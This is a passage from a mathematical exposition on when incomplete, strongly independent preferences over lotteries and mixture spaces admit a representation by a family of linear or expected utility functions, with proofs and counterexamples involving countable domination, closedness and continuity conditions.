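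To prove this, let F be the set of all w in C for which v − λw is in C for some λ > 0. F is a convex cone that contains v. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are in C and their sum is in F. Then v − λ(w₁ + w₂) is in C for some λ > 0, and adding λw₂ shows that v − λw₁ is in C. So w₁ is in F, and the same argument works for w₂. F is therefore a face. Any face that contains v also contains F, because for each w in F, v is the sum of λw and v − λw for some λ > 0, and both are in C.

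Each Archimedean class therefore corresponds to a face of the form Φ(v), which McCarthy and colleagues call a regular face. The Archimedean axiom allows at most two regular faces. Singleton domination requires that C be a regular face, and CD requires that countably many regular faces cover C.

A face need not be regular. When S is infinite in the welfare example, every gain lies in a face smaller than C, namely the set of gains that benefit no additional people, so no gain has C as the smallest face containing it. CD also does not limit the number of Archimedean classes. A round cone in three dimensions has a separate class for each of the uncountably many rays on its surface, but any gain in its interior dominates them all.

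### The proof

Let C be the positive cone of a preference that satisfies mixture continuity and CD. As in the earlier proofs, for each vector v outside C we need a linear functional that is nonnegative on C and negative at v. For any vectors v and w, we write v ≽ w if v − w is in C.

**Step 1: a countable cofinal set.** Let Z be the set of vectors n(x − y), where n is a positive whole number and (x, y) is in D. Z is countable. For any gain w, some pair (x, y) in D has a multiple λ(x − y) ≽ w. Rounding λ up to a whole number n gives a vector in Z that is also at least as good as w. This property makes Z cofinal in C.

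**Step 2. Separation in a small subspace.** Let W be the span of Z together with v. W has countable dimension, and C ∩ W is algebraically closed because C is. The countable-dimension theorem therefore gives a linear functional L on W that is nonnegative on C ∩ W and negative at v.

**Step 3 (extension to the other gains).** Let Y be the span of C and v. Every vector in Y is a multiple of v plus a finite combination of gains. If we replace each gain in the combination with a vector from Z that is at least as good, and each coefficient with its absolute value, we get a vector in W that is at least as good as the original. Since W contains such a vector for every vector in Y, a theorem that Kantorovich proved in 1937 implies that L extends to a linear functional on Y that is nonnegative on C. Any linear extension of this functional to the whole space V is also nonnegative on C, because C lies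 inside Y.

Repeating this for every v outside C gives a family of functionals, and their restrictions to the mixture space form a multi-representation.

#### Why the extension is possible

Kantorovich's theorem works by adding one vector at a time. Suppose L is defined on W and we want to choose a value γ for some h in Y outside W. Two conditions apply:

- γ ≥ L(z) for every z in W with h ≽ z.
- γ ≤ L(z′) for every z′ in W with z′ ≽ h.

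Every vector in Y has a vector in W above it, so some z′ in W lies above h. Applying the same fact to −h gives some z in W below h. Whenever z′ ≽ h ≽ z, the difference z′ − z is a gain in W, so L(z) ≤ L(z′). The lower limits therefore never exceed the upper ones, and a suitable γ exists.

To check that the extended functional is nonnegative on gains, suppose ah + w is in C, with w in W. If a is positive, then h ≽ −w/a, so γ ≥ −L(w)/a and aγ + L(w) ≥ 0. If a is negative, then −w/a ≽ h, so γ ≤ −L(w)/a and again aγ + L(w) ≥ 0. If a = 0, the result already holds for L. Paulsen and Tomforde give the full argument in *Vector spaces with an order unit* (2007), including the use of Zorn's lemma to continue the process through infinitely many steps. They assume that no two different vectors are indifferent, but this part of the argument does not need that assumption.

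The extension failed in the earlier example of a plane that touches a round cone along one ray. No vector in that plane is above the cone's axis, so there are no upper limits on the axis's value. The lower limits increase without bound, so no real number satisfies them all. A cofinal subspace prevents this by giving every vector at least one upper limit.

### Properness and the search for a primitive axiom

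Shapley and Baucells had already proved a version of the theorem in 1998 for spaces of any dimension. They assumed that the preference was mixture continuous and proper. A preference is proper if C contains a point p from which one can move a short way in every direction within the span of C without leaving C.

McCarthy and colleagues quote an objection to this assumption from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, who found it hard to see "what sort of a primitive axiom on a preference relation would support" it. Unlike strong independence, which is a condition on how a person ranks options, properness is a condition on a cone that mathematicians build from those rankings, so it is less clear what a person would have to do to satisfy or violate it.

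McCarthy and colleagues reply that properness is equivalent to singleton domination, which can be stated using only options, mixtures and rankings. Suppose p is a point of the kind that properness requires, and w is any gain. Since −w is in the span of C, p − εw is in C for some ε > 0, so p dominates w. Conversely, suppose p dominates every gain. Any vector in the span of C is a difference w₁ − w₂ of two gains. For some ε > 0, p − εw₂ is in C. Adding εw₁ gives p + ε(w₁ − w₂), which is also in C.

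This answers the objection as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok stated it, but it does not show that a rational person's preferences must satisfy singleton domination. The axiom is easy to accept when there is a best and a worst option, but the stochastic dominance preference over unlimited sums of money violates it and does not seem irrational.

In 2017 McCarthy and colleagues used a related condition called Polarization. It requires two options P⁺ and P⁻, with P⁺ ≽ P⁻, such that for all options x and y,

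xκP⁺ ≽ yκP⁻ for all small enough κ > 0.

For any options x and y, the advantage of P⁺ over P⁻ thus outweighs a small enough chance of getting x instead of y. If P⁺ is a best option and P⁻ a worst one, the condition holds for every κ up to ½.

Polarization is stronger than singleton domination because it also covers unranked x and y. The person who compares sums of money only when the chance of survival is the same satisfies singleton domination, since a gain of money dominates every other gain they recognise. But no gain of money makes up for even a small change in the chance of survival, so they violate Polarization.

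#### Upper and lower limits from one gain

With singleton domination, the proof of the representation theorem needs separation only in the subspace that p and v span, which has at most two dimensions. Suppose there is also a best option g and a worst option b, with g ≻ b, and normalise the utility functions so that g has utility 1 and b has utility 0. For an option x, let the lower limit be the largest p for which x ≽ gpb, and the upper limit the smallest p for which gpb ≽ x. A theorem of Paulsen and Tomforde implies that the utilities of x under the normalised functions that respect the preference make up exactly the interval between these limits. For the middling prize m, the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, as before.

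These intervals alone do not determine the preference. Two options with the same interval, such as 0.3 to 0.7, can be unranked, or one can be better than the other under every function. To compare x and y, one has to apply the same method to x − y, measured in units of g − b. If x ≽ y is false, the lower limit for this difference is negative, because otherwise algebraic closure would put x − y in C. Some function that respects the preference then gives x less utility than y.

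### Preferences that fail the test

Countably many utility functions can represent a preference that violates CD. Suppose the welfare example has one person for every real number. For each interval with rational endpoints, take the function that sums the welfare of everyone in the interval. If option A is at least as good as option B for every person, every sum is at least as high under A. If A is worse than B for someone, some interval contains that person and no one else whose welfare differs between A and B, because only finitely many people's welfare differs. The sum over that interval is then lower under A, so these countably many functions represent the preference.

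McCarthy and colleagues use a different example, the set of all infinite sequences of real numbers, where f ≽ g if f(n) ≥ g(n) for every n. The functions that read off the first term, the second term and so on represent this preference. Suppose that it satisfied CD. By Step 1 of the proof, there would be a list of gains f₁, f₂, f₃, … that contained one at least as good as any given gain. Define a new gain f by

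f(k) = f_k(k) + 1.

The kth term of f is larger than the kth term of f_k, so f_k is not at least as good as f. This holds for every k, so no gain on the list is at least as good as f, which contradicts the assumption.

The same idea works for stochastic dominance over money if we allow lotteries with infinitely many prizes. Take any countable list of ranked pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …. Choose increasing sums t₁, t₂, t₃, … such that each of the lotteries x₁ to x_n has at most a 1 in 4ⁿ chance of paying t_n or more. Let s be the lottery that pays t_n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each n. Its chance of paying t_n or more is 2/2ⁿ. If λ times the gain from y_k to x_k at least matched the gain from $0 to s, then we would have λ/4ⁿ ≥ 2/2ⁿ, and hence λ ≥ 2ⁿ⁺¹, for every n from k onwards. No λ satisfies this, so no pair on the list weakly dominates (s, $0).

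Stochastic dominance satisfies CD for simple lotteries but violates it when we add these other lotteries, although the person applies the same rule to both. The bounded increasing utility functions represent the preference in both cases. CD is therefore hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. A person who prefers higher chances of more money has no reason to change their mind on learning that no countable set of gains dominates all the others.

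Removing options can also make CD fail. In the welfare example, suppose S is uncountable but we allow all bounded functions, so some options affect everyone. Giving each person one unit of welfare then dominates every other gain, and singleton domination holds. If we keep only the options that affect finitely many people, CD fails. But a multi-representation remains valid when we remove options, since the same functions still represent the remaining comparisons.

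When a preference fails the test, it can therefore help to extend it to a larger set of options on which it passes. For stochastic dominance over lotteries with infinitely many prizes, adding one prize better than any sum of money is enough. That prize is a best option and $0 is a worst, so we only have to check that the enlarged preference is mixture continuous, which it is. This method does not work for the ticket preference, because adding a best prize and keeping mixture continuity forces the person to rank s at least as high as o.

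McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that CD is far from necessary and see no satisfactory way to weaken it. It is mainly useful as a test that one can often verify with a short list of benchmark options. The Archimedean axiom is more plausibly a principle about values, since it rules out one gain being infinitely larger than another. But for incomplete preferences it also rules out ordinary disagreements between utility functions, such as the one over the value of m.

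## Topological tests: closed upper and lower sets, and closed graphs

Countable domination guarantees a multi-representation, but many preferences without countable domination also have one. We can instead look for a stronger continuity axiom. Mixture continuity only concerns limits along line segments. If we put a topology on the mixture space, we can require a preference to respect limits reached in other ways too.

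### The weak topology

The weak topology on any mixture space M is the coarsest topology in which every mixture-preserving function is continuous. To specify a neighbourhood of an option x, we choose finitely many mixture-preserving functions u₁, …, u_m and a tolerance ε > 0. The neighbourhood contains every option y with |uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)| < ε for each i. The functions do not have to agree with anyone's preferences. For simple lotteries, the mixture-preserving functions are the expected utilities under any assignment of numbers to prizes, however extreme.

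An option x is in the closure of a set if every neighbourhood of x contains a member of the set, and a set is closed if it contains its closure. With finitely many prizes, this is the usual Euclidean notion. With infinitely many, it is harder for one lottery to be close to another. For example, a lottery that pays $n with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise does not converge to a sure $0 as n grows, because its expected value is always $1.

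McCarthy and colleagues study two axioms that use this topology:

- **Continuity (Con):** for every option x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set (the upper set of x), and so do the options that x is at least as good as (the lower set).
- **Closedness (Cl):** the ranked pairs form a closed set in M × M, where (x′, y′) is near (x, y) if x′ is near x and y′ is near y.

Con holds one option fixed while the other varies, and Cl lets both vary. Con and Cl are not equivalent, although the Herstein–Milnor condition and weak continuity, which differ in the same way, are equivalent under strong independence.

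For every mixture preorder, a multi-representation (MR) implies Cl, Cl implies Con, and Con implies mixture continuity (MC):

MR ⇒ Cl ⇒ Con ⇒ MC.

For the first implication, let U be a multi-representation. For each u in U, the difference u(x) − u(y) is continuous in (x, y), so the pairs with u(x) ≥ u(y) form a closed set. The set of ranked pairs is the intersection of these closed sets over all u in U, so it is also closed.

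For the second, fix x. The upper set of x is the preimage of the set of ranked pairs under the continuous map y ↦ (y, x), so it is closed. The same argument with the map y ↦ (x, y) shows that the lower set is closed.

For the third, xαy varies continuously with α in the weak topology, so Con implies the Herstein–Milnor condition and hence mixture continuity.

If countable domination (CD) holds, mixture continuity implies MR, so all four conditions are equivalent. CD holds in every mixture space of countable dimension. Any example that separates the conditions must therefore violate CD.

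### A mixture continuous preference that violates Con

The ticket preference is mixture continuous but violates Con. The person does not rank s and o, but s is in the closure of the upper set of o.

Take any neighbourhood of s, given by functions u₁, …, u_m and a tolerance ε. For each ticket t, some whole number exceeds every |uᵢ(t)|. Since there are uncountably many tickets, a single number N works for infinitely many of them, and we can choose N large enough to exceed every |uᵢ(s)| too. Choose n of these tickets. The person's list includes the lottery that gives s with probability n/(n+1) and otherwise one of the n tickets at random. Its expected utility under each uᵢ differs from uᵢ(s) by less than 2N/(n+1), which is below ε when n is large. Every neighbourhood of s therefore contains a lottery that the person accepts in exchange for o, so Con would require s ≽ o, which is false.

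The tickets in this argument depend on the neighbourhood, and no countable list of tickets works for every neighbourhood. This is why a preference can respect the limits of all convergent sequences and still violate Con.

McCarthy and colleagues make the same point with the cone K, taking the whole vector space V as the mixture space. K is then the upper set of the option 0, and it is not weakly closed.

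When M is a vector space, the positive cone is the upper set of 0, so Con makes the cone weakly closed and a multi-representation exists. On vector spaces, MR, Cl and Con are therefore equivalent, and only mixture continuity is weaker. The options form a vector space in the examples of welfare and moving for money. Lotteries do not form a vector space, because probabilities cannot be negative.

### Ranked pairs that converge to an unranked pair

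In other mixture spaces, the upper set of an option may reveal only a small part of the cone. For example, if y is a lottery, moving from y to another lottery can reduce the probability of a prize only if y gives that prize positive probability. Con applies to each such part separately, and every part can be closed even if the whole cone is not.

McCarthy and colleagues construct an example from the vectors b₀ and b_t of the ticket example. An option is a pair of vectors (v, w), where v has nonnegative coefficients and w may involve only b₀ and tickets with positive coefficients in v. We can think of v as a stock of tickets and w as a trade that may use only tickets in stock. The person compares two options only if they have the same stock, and then (v, w) ≽ (v, w′) if w − w′ is in K.

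Any option ranked against a given option (v, w) has the same stock, which contains finitely many tickets. The upper set of (v, w) is therefore a shifted copy of a finite-dimensional slice of K, and its lower set is a shifted copy of the same slice with signs reversed. All such slices are closed, so Con holds.

To see that Cl fails, take a set A of n tickets and let the stock be y_A, the sum of the vectors b_t for the tickets in A, divided by n². With this stock, the person ranks the trade y_A + b₀ at least as high as no trade:

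(y_A, y_A + b₀) ≽ (y_A, 0).

Given any finite list of linear functionals, we can again choose A from infinitely many tickets on which they are all bounded by some N, so that their values on y_A are at most N/n. So every neighbourhood of the pair ((0, b₀), (0, 0)) contains one of these ranked pairs. But the person does not rank (0, b₀) above (0, 0), because b₀ is not in K.

The two options in each ranked pair share a stock, and the stock changes from pair to pair. Fixing either option also fixes the stock, so the other option can no longer converge as it does across the pairs. The problem therefore does not appear in any upper or lower set.

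Simple lotteries can behave in the same way. Give each ticket t a twin t′, and add two more prizes, a and a′. Suppose that for every set of n tickets, the person ranks the first of these lotteries at least as high as the second:

- a with probability n/(n+1), and otherwise a random ticket from the set;
- a′ with probability n/(n+1), and otherwise the twin of a random ticket from the set.

The only other comparisons are those that follow from these. The counterexample for sequences in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* starts from the same comparisons.

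This preference also satisfies Con. Suppose x ≽ y. Then x gives a higher probability than y to every ticket that the comparison involves, and a lower probability to its twin. If we fix y, the comparison can involve only the finitely many tickets whose twins have positive probability in y. If we fix x, it can involve only the finitely many tickets with positive probability in x. Upper and lower sets therefore come from finite-dimensional slices of the cone, which are closed because finitely many comparisons generate them.

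With the same choice of tickets as before, suitable pairs of lotteries from the list come arbitrarily close to the pair (a, a′) as n grows. But the person does not rank a and a′, because every comparison between two different options involves at least one ticket. Cl therefore fails and the preference has no multi-representation, so Con does not guarantee one even for simple lotteries.

### Whether closedness is enough

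In 2021 McCarthy and colleagues left open whether Cl implies MR on every mixture space. They knew of no nontrivial condition that was both necessary and sufficient for MR, and Cl was the natural candidate. In *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, Leonetti asked the same question about simple lotteries over an arbitrary set of prizes.

The answer to both questions is yes. The two proofs below are not from the papers that posed the questions, but they are short enough to check line by line. The first works only for simple lotteries, and the second works for every mixture space.

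#### Simple lotteries

For simple lotteries, a vector v in V has an entry v(z) for each prize z, and only finitely many entries are nonzero. If v is nonzero, its positive part v⁺ and negative part v⁻ have the same total, and dividing both by that total gives two lotteries with no prize in common, as with finitely many prizes.

We would like to take vectors in C that approach v, split each in this way, and apply Cl to the resulting pairs of lotteries. This requires the positive parts to converge when the vectors do. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* contains a theorem of this form that assumes the positive part is continuous. This assumption fails in the weak topology when there are infinitely many prizes. A neighbourhood of 0 restricts only finitely many linear functionals, so it contains a line through 0, and the positive parts of the vectors on that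 line are unbounded.

A finer topology solves the problem. For each function h that assigns a positive weight to every prize, measure the size of v by the weighted sum

‖v‖_h = Σ h(z)|v(z)|,

where z ranges over the prizes. Let a neighbourhood of v contain all vectors w for which ‖w − v‖_h is below some tolerance. This topology has three useful properties:

1. Every linear functional is continuous. If the functional assigns the value u(z) to prize z, its value at v is at most Σ |u(z)||v(z)| in absolute value, and we can use weights h(z) larger than |u(z)|.
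2. A convex set has the same closure in this topology as in the weak topology. Both are locally convex and have the same continuous linear functionals, so a point outside the closure in either topology can be separated from the set by the same kind of half-space.
3. Positive parts vary continuously, because |v⁺(z) − w⁺(z)| ≤ |v(z) − w(z)| for every prize z. The same is true of negative parts.

Now suppose that Cl holds, and let v be a nonzero vector in the weak closure of C. By the second property, some net of vectors vᵢ in C converges to v in the finer topology. (A net is like a sequence, except that its index set need not be countable.) By the third property, vᵢ⁺ converges to v⁺ and vᵢ⁻ to v⁻. The totals mᵢ of vᵢ⁺ converge to the total m of v⁺, which is positive.

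Dividing by these totals gives lotteries pᵢ = vᵢ⁺/mᵢ and qᵢ = vᵢ⁻/mᵢ, with limits p = v⁺/m and q = v⁻/m. Each pᵢ − qᵢ is in C, so pᵢ ≽ qᵢ. Cl implies p ≽ q, so v = m(p − q) is in C. The cone is therefore weakly closed, and a multi-representation exists.

#### Every mixture space

A general convex set M has no prizes, so its vectors have no positive and negative parts. We can still write each vector as λ(x − y) with x and y in M, usually in many ways. But the pairs we choose for a convergent net need not converge, and the multiples λ need not stay bounded. The general proof therefore considers all the pairs near a given pair at once, instead of choosing one pair for each vector.

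Suppose that Cl holds, and let v be a vector outside C. As before, we need a linear functional that is nonnegative on C and negative at v. Multiplying v by a positive number changes nothing, so we can assume that v = ½(a − b) for some a and b in M. Let

x₀ = a and y₀ = a½b.

Then x₀ − y₀ = v, so x₀ ≽ y₀ is false. By Cl, (x₀, y₀) has a neighbourhood H that contains no ranked pair. We can choose H to be convex, because finitely many inequalities between mixture-preserving functions and constants are enough to define a neighbourhood.

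Let D be the set of all differences x − y with (x, y) in H. D is convex. It is disjoint from C because x − y is in C only if x ≽ y. We now check that D extends a little way from v in every direction.

Every direction in V is a positive multiple of s − t for some s and t in M. For small ε > 0, mix a little of a½s into x₀ and a little of b½t into y₀:

x_ε = (1−ε)x₀ + ε(a½s)

y_ε = (1−ε)y₀ + ε(b½t)

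Both options are in M, and their difference is

x_ε − y_ε = (1−ε)v + ε(v + ½(s − t)) = v + (ε/2)(s − t).

As ε tends to 0, the pair (x_ε, y_ε) converges to (x₀, y₀), so it is in H for all small enough ε. D therefore contains a short segment from v in the direction s − t.

The separation argument from the proof for countable dimension now applies, with D as the convex set around v, and gives a multi-representation.

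Cl and MR are therefore equivalent for every mixture preorder, and the chain becomes

MR ⇔ Cl ⇒ Con ⇒ MC.

When a preference satisfies strong independence but has no multi-representation, there is a pair (x, y) for which x ≽ y is false although every neighbourhood of the pair contains a ranked pair. For the ticket preference, (s, o) is such a pair. One can test Cl without first finding a family that respects the preference, because Cl refers only to the ranking and to nearness between options. But the equivalence gives no new reason to think that rational preferences have multi-representations, since anyone who rejects one condition can reject the other.

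#### When Con is enough

The same method shows that Con implies MR whenever M contains an option c from which one can move a short way in every direction in V without leaving M. Let v be outside C, scaled so that c + 2v is in M. The option c + v is halfway between c and c + 2v, so one can also move a short way from it in every direction within M. Since c + v is not at least as good as c, Con implies that it has a convex neighbourhood in M containing no option at least as good as c. Subtracting c from every option in this neighbourhood gives a convex set that can replace D in the proof.

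In a vector space, every option has this kind of room. With finitely many prizes, any lottery that gives every prize positive probability has it too. When there are infinitely many prizes, no simple lottery does, because each one gives some prize probability 0, which cannot be lowered. The preference with twin tickets relies on this limitation.

### Closed preferences without mixtures

Economists also study preorders on spaces where options cannot be mixed, or where independence is not a reasonable requirement. There they look for a continuous multi-utility representation, a family of continuous functions that represents the preorder in the usual way but need not preserve mixtures. The existence of such a family implies Cl, by the same argument as before. Whether the converse holds depends heavily on the space.

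Levin proved that every closed preorder on a space has a continuous multi-utility representation if the space is Hausdorff (distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods), locally compact (every point has a compact neighbourhood) and σ-compact (countably many compact sets cover the space). Euclidean spaces satisfy all three conditions. *On continuous multi-utility representations of semi-closed and closed preorders* (Bosi and Herden, 2015) proves a converse for connected metrizable spaces. If every closed preorder on such a space has a continuous multi-utility representation, the space must be locally compact and have a countable base of open sets. Among normed vector spaces, only the finite-dimensional ones meet both requirements.

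Without independence, it is also much easier for a preorder to satisfy Con but violate Cl. On the interval from 0 to 1, take points x₁, x₂, x₃, … that converge to 0 and points y₁, y₂, y₃, … that converge to 1, all different and all strictly between 0 and 1. Rank each xₙ above yₙ, and leave all other pairs of distinct points unranked. Every upper and lower set has at most two members, so Con holds. But the ranked pairs (xₙ, yₙ) converge to (0, 1), which is unranked, so Cl fails. Bosi and Herden use this idea to show that, in a Hausdorff space where every point has a countable base of neighbourhoods, Con implies Cl for all preorders only if at most one point is not isolated. Strong independence rules out the example on the interval, because a person who ranks x₁ above y₁ must then rank every other pair that differs in the same direction.

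#### A closed preference with no linear utilities

The choice of topology matters even when a preference satisfies strong independence. McCarthy and colleagues give the spaces Lᵖ[0,1] with 0 < p < 1 as examples where some closed preorders have no continuous multi-utility representation. These spaces are connected and metrizable but not locally compact, so the theorem of Bosi and Herden applies to them. Their only continuous linear functional is 0.

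Take p = ½. The options are functions f on the interval from 0 to 1 for which

|f| = ∫ √|f(t)| dt

is finite, and the distance between f and g is |f − g|. Functions that differ only on a set of length zero count as the same option. Suppose f(t) is a person's income at time t, and let f ≽ g if f(t) ≥ g(t) at almost every time. This preference satisfies strong independence, and the ranked pairs form a closed set under this distance.

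The preference has a continuous multi-utility representation, consisting of the integrals of arctan f(t) over each measurable set of times. These integrals are continuous and finite, and together they determine whether f is at least as large as g almost everywhere. They do not preserve mixtures, however, because arctan is not linear. Integrating f itself would preserve mixtures, but the integral need not be finite. For example, f(t) = 1/t is one of the options, since ∫ 1/√t dt = 2, but its integral is infinite.

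No other mixture-preserving functions can take the place of these integrals. Suppose that a linear functional L respects the preference and L(f) = 1 for some f ≥ 0. For each whole number k, divide the interval into 4ᵏ parts so that each part contributes equally to |f|. This splits f into 4ᵏ pieces whose L-values sum to 1, so at least one piece has an L-value of 1/4ᵏ or more. Multiply that piece by 4ᵏ and call the result h_k. Then

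L(h_k) ≥ 1 and |h_k| = 2ᵏ × |f|/4ᵏ = |f|/2ᵏ.

The sizes |h_k| add up to |f|, so the infinite sum h = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is also one of the options. It is at least as large as h₁ + … + h_K for every K, so L(h) ≥ K for every K, which is impossible. Therefore every mixture-preserving function that respects the preference is constant, and there is no multi-representation.

This does not contradict the equivalence of Cl and MR, which concerns the weak topology. The proof relies on a small convex neighbourhood H, and no such neighbourhood exists under the distance used here. If we divide f into n pieces that contribute equally to |f| and multiply each piece by n, then f is the average of the n resulting functions, each of which has size |f|/√n. A convex set that contains all sufficiently small functions therefore contains every function.

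The preference is still mixture continuous, because points on a line segment converge to its endpoint under this distance. Like the preference in the ticket example, it satisfies mixture continuity and strong independence but has no multi-representation, and it is more familiar. The person simply wants more income at almost every time, yet no nonconstant linear utility function respects that preference on this set of options.

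## From linear functionals to expected utilities on lotteries

A multi-representation consists of functions on lotteries, but economists usually want utilities on prizes. If u assigns a number to each prize, E_p[u] denotes the expected value of u under the lottery p. A function U on lotteries is expectational if there is a u such that U(p) = E_p[u] for every lottery p.

### When a mixture-preserving function is an expected utility

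On simple lotteries, every mixture-preserving function is expectational, because each lottery is a mixture of finitely many sure prizes. This argument fails for lotteries that are not simple. For Borel lotteries over amounts from $0 to $100, let D(p) be 1 minus the total of the probabilities that p gives to individual amounts. D is 0 for every sure amount, 1 for the uniform lottery, and ¾ for a lottery that pays $10 with probability ¼ and otherwise a uniformly random amount. D preserves mixtures, because mixing two lotteries averages the probabilities they give to each amount, using the mixture's weights. But if D were the expected value of some function u, then u(x) would equal D at the sure amount x, which is 0, so D would be 0 for every lottery, including the uniform one.

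Ranking lotteries by D gives a complete, strongly independent and mixture continuous preference. This preference has a mixture-preserving utility, by Herstein and Milnor's theorem, but no expected utility representation. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok consider this the main difficulty with the approach of Shapley and Baucells, which produces linear functionals without determining when they are expected utilities.

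A continuity condition that accounts for the distance between prizes excludes D. Let p_n give probability 1/n to each of the sums 100/n, 200/n, …, 100. As n grows, p_n becomes hard to tell apart from the uniform lottery, but D(p_n) = 0 for every n. The narrow topology expresses this kind of closeness. A sequence p_n converges narrowly to p if E_{p_n}[f] tends to E_p[f] for every bounded continuous function f on the prizes.

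If the prizes form a compact metric space, every narrowly continuous mixture-preserving function U is expectational. Let u(x) be the value of U at the sure lottery on x. When prizes converge, so do the corresponding sure lotteries, so u is continuous. Any Borel lottery p is the narrow limit of simple lotteries p_n, for which U(p_n) = E_{p_n}[u]. The left side tends to U(p) and the right side to E_p[u], so U(p) = E_p[u].

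Probabilists often call narrow convergence "weak convergence", but it differs from convergence in the weak topology of the previous sections. A sure $1/n converges narrowly to a sure $0, but not weakly, because some utility function gives $0 the value 0 and every other sum the value 1. Since more sequences of lotteries converge narrowly, a closed graph in the narrow topology is a stronger requirement. The preferences of someone who needs $50 for a ticket home, and has no other use for money, violate it, because $0 is as good for this person as $(50 − 1/n) for every n, but worse than $50.

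### The theorem for compact prize spaces

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved the central theorem for Borel lotteries. Let X be a compact metric space of prizes and ≽ a preorder on the Borel lotteries over X. Then ≽ satisfies one-way independence and has a closed graph in the narrow topology if and only if there is a set U of continuous functions on X such that

p ≽ q exactly when no function u in U has a lower expected value under p than under q.

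The graph of ≽ is closed if p ≽ q whenever p_n ≽ q_n for every n and p_n and q_n converge narrowly to p and q. Sequences are enough to check this because the narrow topology on these lotteries is given by a metric.

First-order stochastic dominance illustrates the theorem. The obvious utilities for it are step functions, which assign 1 to sums of t or more and 0 to smaller sums. These are not continuous, but a family of continuous utilities also represents dominance, so dominance still has a closed graph. *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) replaces each step with ramps. The ramp at a with steepness n is 0 up to a, rises linearly to 1 at a + 1/n, and stays there.

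The value of this ramp at x is n times the length of the part of the interval from a to a + 1/n that lies below x. Its expected value is therefore the average, over all s in that interval, of the chance of winning more than s. If p dominates q, every ramp has at least as high an expected value under p as under q. Conversely, if this holds for every ramp, then p dominates q, because the expected value of the ramp at a tends to the chance of winning more than a as n grows.

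Dominance does not rank $50 for certain against a coin toss between $0 and $100, because two ramps order them differently. The ramp from $49 to $50 gives the sure $50 an expected utility of 1 and the toss ½, while the ramp from $50 to $51 gives them 0 and ½.

Many people's preferences respect dominance but also rank pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok consider preferences that satisfy the two axioms when prizes lie in a closed interval. They show that such a preference ranks p strictly above q whenever p strictly dominates q if and only if it has a family of continuous utilities in which every function is weakly increasing and, for any two different sums, at least one function gives the larger sum a higher value. No single function has to be strictly increasing, so one may be flat above $50 and another flat below it.

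To see why this is enough, let Q_p(s) be the sum at quantile s of p, so that Q_p(½) is the median. The expected value of u is the average of u(Q_p(s)) over s from 0 to 1. If p strictly dominates q, then Q_p is never below Q_q and is higher at some s. Some u in the family gives Q_p(s) a higher value than Q_q(s). Quantiles are continuous from the left and u is continuous everywhere, so u(Q_p) also exceeds u(Q_q) over a short interval below s, and the average difference is positive.

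#### How the proof shows that the cone is closed

As in finite dimension, the proof separates the positive cone C from each vector outside it. The vectors are now signed measures on X, and v_n converges to v when the integral of every continuous function against v_n converges to its integral against v. Most of the work is in showing that C is closed under this convergence.

Suppose that nonzero vectors v_n in C converge to v. As with simple lotteries, we divide the positive and negative parts of v_n by their common total m_n, which gives lotteries r_n and w_n with

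v_n = m_n(r_n − w_n),

and r_n ≽ w_n because v_n is in C.

The multiples m_n stay bounded. For each continuous f, the integrals of f against v_n converge, so they are bounded, and by the Banach–Steinhaus theorem these separate bounds imply a single bound on m_n. This excludes, for example, taking v_n to be n times the difference between a sure $(50 + 1/n) and a sure $50. If f is differentiable, its integral against v_n tends to the slope of f at 50. But for f(x) = √|x − 50| the integral is √n, so the sequence does not converge.

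Because X is compact, every sequence of lotteries has a narrowly convergent subsequence. We can therefore pass to a subsequence along which m_n, r_n and w_n converge to m, r and w. Since ≽ has a closed graph, r ≽ w, so v = m(r − w) is in C.

This shows that C contains the limits of its convergent sequences. Since C is convex and the signed measures on X form the dual of a separable space, the space of continuous functions on X, the Krein–Šmulian theorem implies that C is closed. In some other spaces, a convex set can contain the limits of its convergent sequences without being closed.

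The separating hyperplane theorem now gives a continuous linear functional for each v outside C, as before. Every functional that is continuous in this topology integrates some continuous function u on X, which is the utility. This step excludes functionals like D.

If prizes can be any sum of money, the proof fails in two places. The sure sums $1, $2, $3 and so on have no convergent subsequence, and, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok note, the Krein–Šmulian theorem no longer applies.

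### Whether closed upper and lower sets are enough

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether one could weaken the closed graph condition to closed upper and lower sets (Con) or to mixture continuity. As we have seen, mixture continuity is not enough when the space is infinite. McCarthy and colleagues left the question open for Con in the narrow topology. The counterexample below, which is not from their paper but is easy to check, shows that Con is not enough either.

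Suppose someone ranks $(60 + 1/n) at least as high as $(20 + 1/n) for every positive integer n. Let p ≽ q exactly when we can turn q into p by moving, for each n, some probability λ_n ≥ 0 from $(20 + 1/n) to $(60 + 1/n). The positive cone consists of all nonnegative multiples of such changes. It is convex, so the relation is transitive and strongly independent.

To check that upper sets are closed, fix q and let p₁, p₂, … be lotteries at least as good as q that converge narrowly to p. For each n, the probability moved from $(20 + 1/n) to obtain p_k from q is at most the probability q gives that sum. These bounds are the same for all k and add up to at most 1. We can therefore choose a subsequence along which the amount moved converges for every n, and the total moved for large n is small uniformly in k. So p results from q by moving the limiting amounts, and p ≽ q. Lower sets are closed for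 the same reason, with bounds set by the probabilities the better lottery gives to the sums $(60 + 1/n).

But the graph is not closed, because the sums $(60 + 1/n) and $(20 + 1/n) converge to $60 and $20, which the person does not rank. So no family of continuous utilities can represent this preference, although a family that includes discontinuous ones can. One such family contains, for each n, the function that is 1 at $(60 + 1/n) and 0 elsewhere, together with all bounded Borel functions that give $(60 + 1/n) and $(20 + 1/n) the same value for every n. Under this family, p ≽ q requires that p differ from q only by shifts of probability from $(20 + 1/n) to $(60 + 1/n).

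A variant works on every infinite compact metric space. Choose two prizes c and d, and further distinct prizes t₁, t₂, … and t′₁, t′₂, … such that both sequences converge to the same prize. Let the person rank t_n½c at least as high as t′_n½d for every n, and again allow infinite sums of the corresponding changes. A closed graph would require c ≽ d, which is false. The argument for upper and lower sets is the same. So Con can replace the closed graph only when there are finitely many prizes.

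### Sequences of simple lotteries

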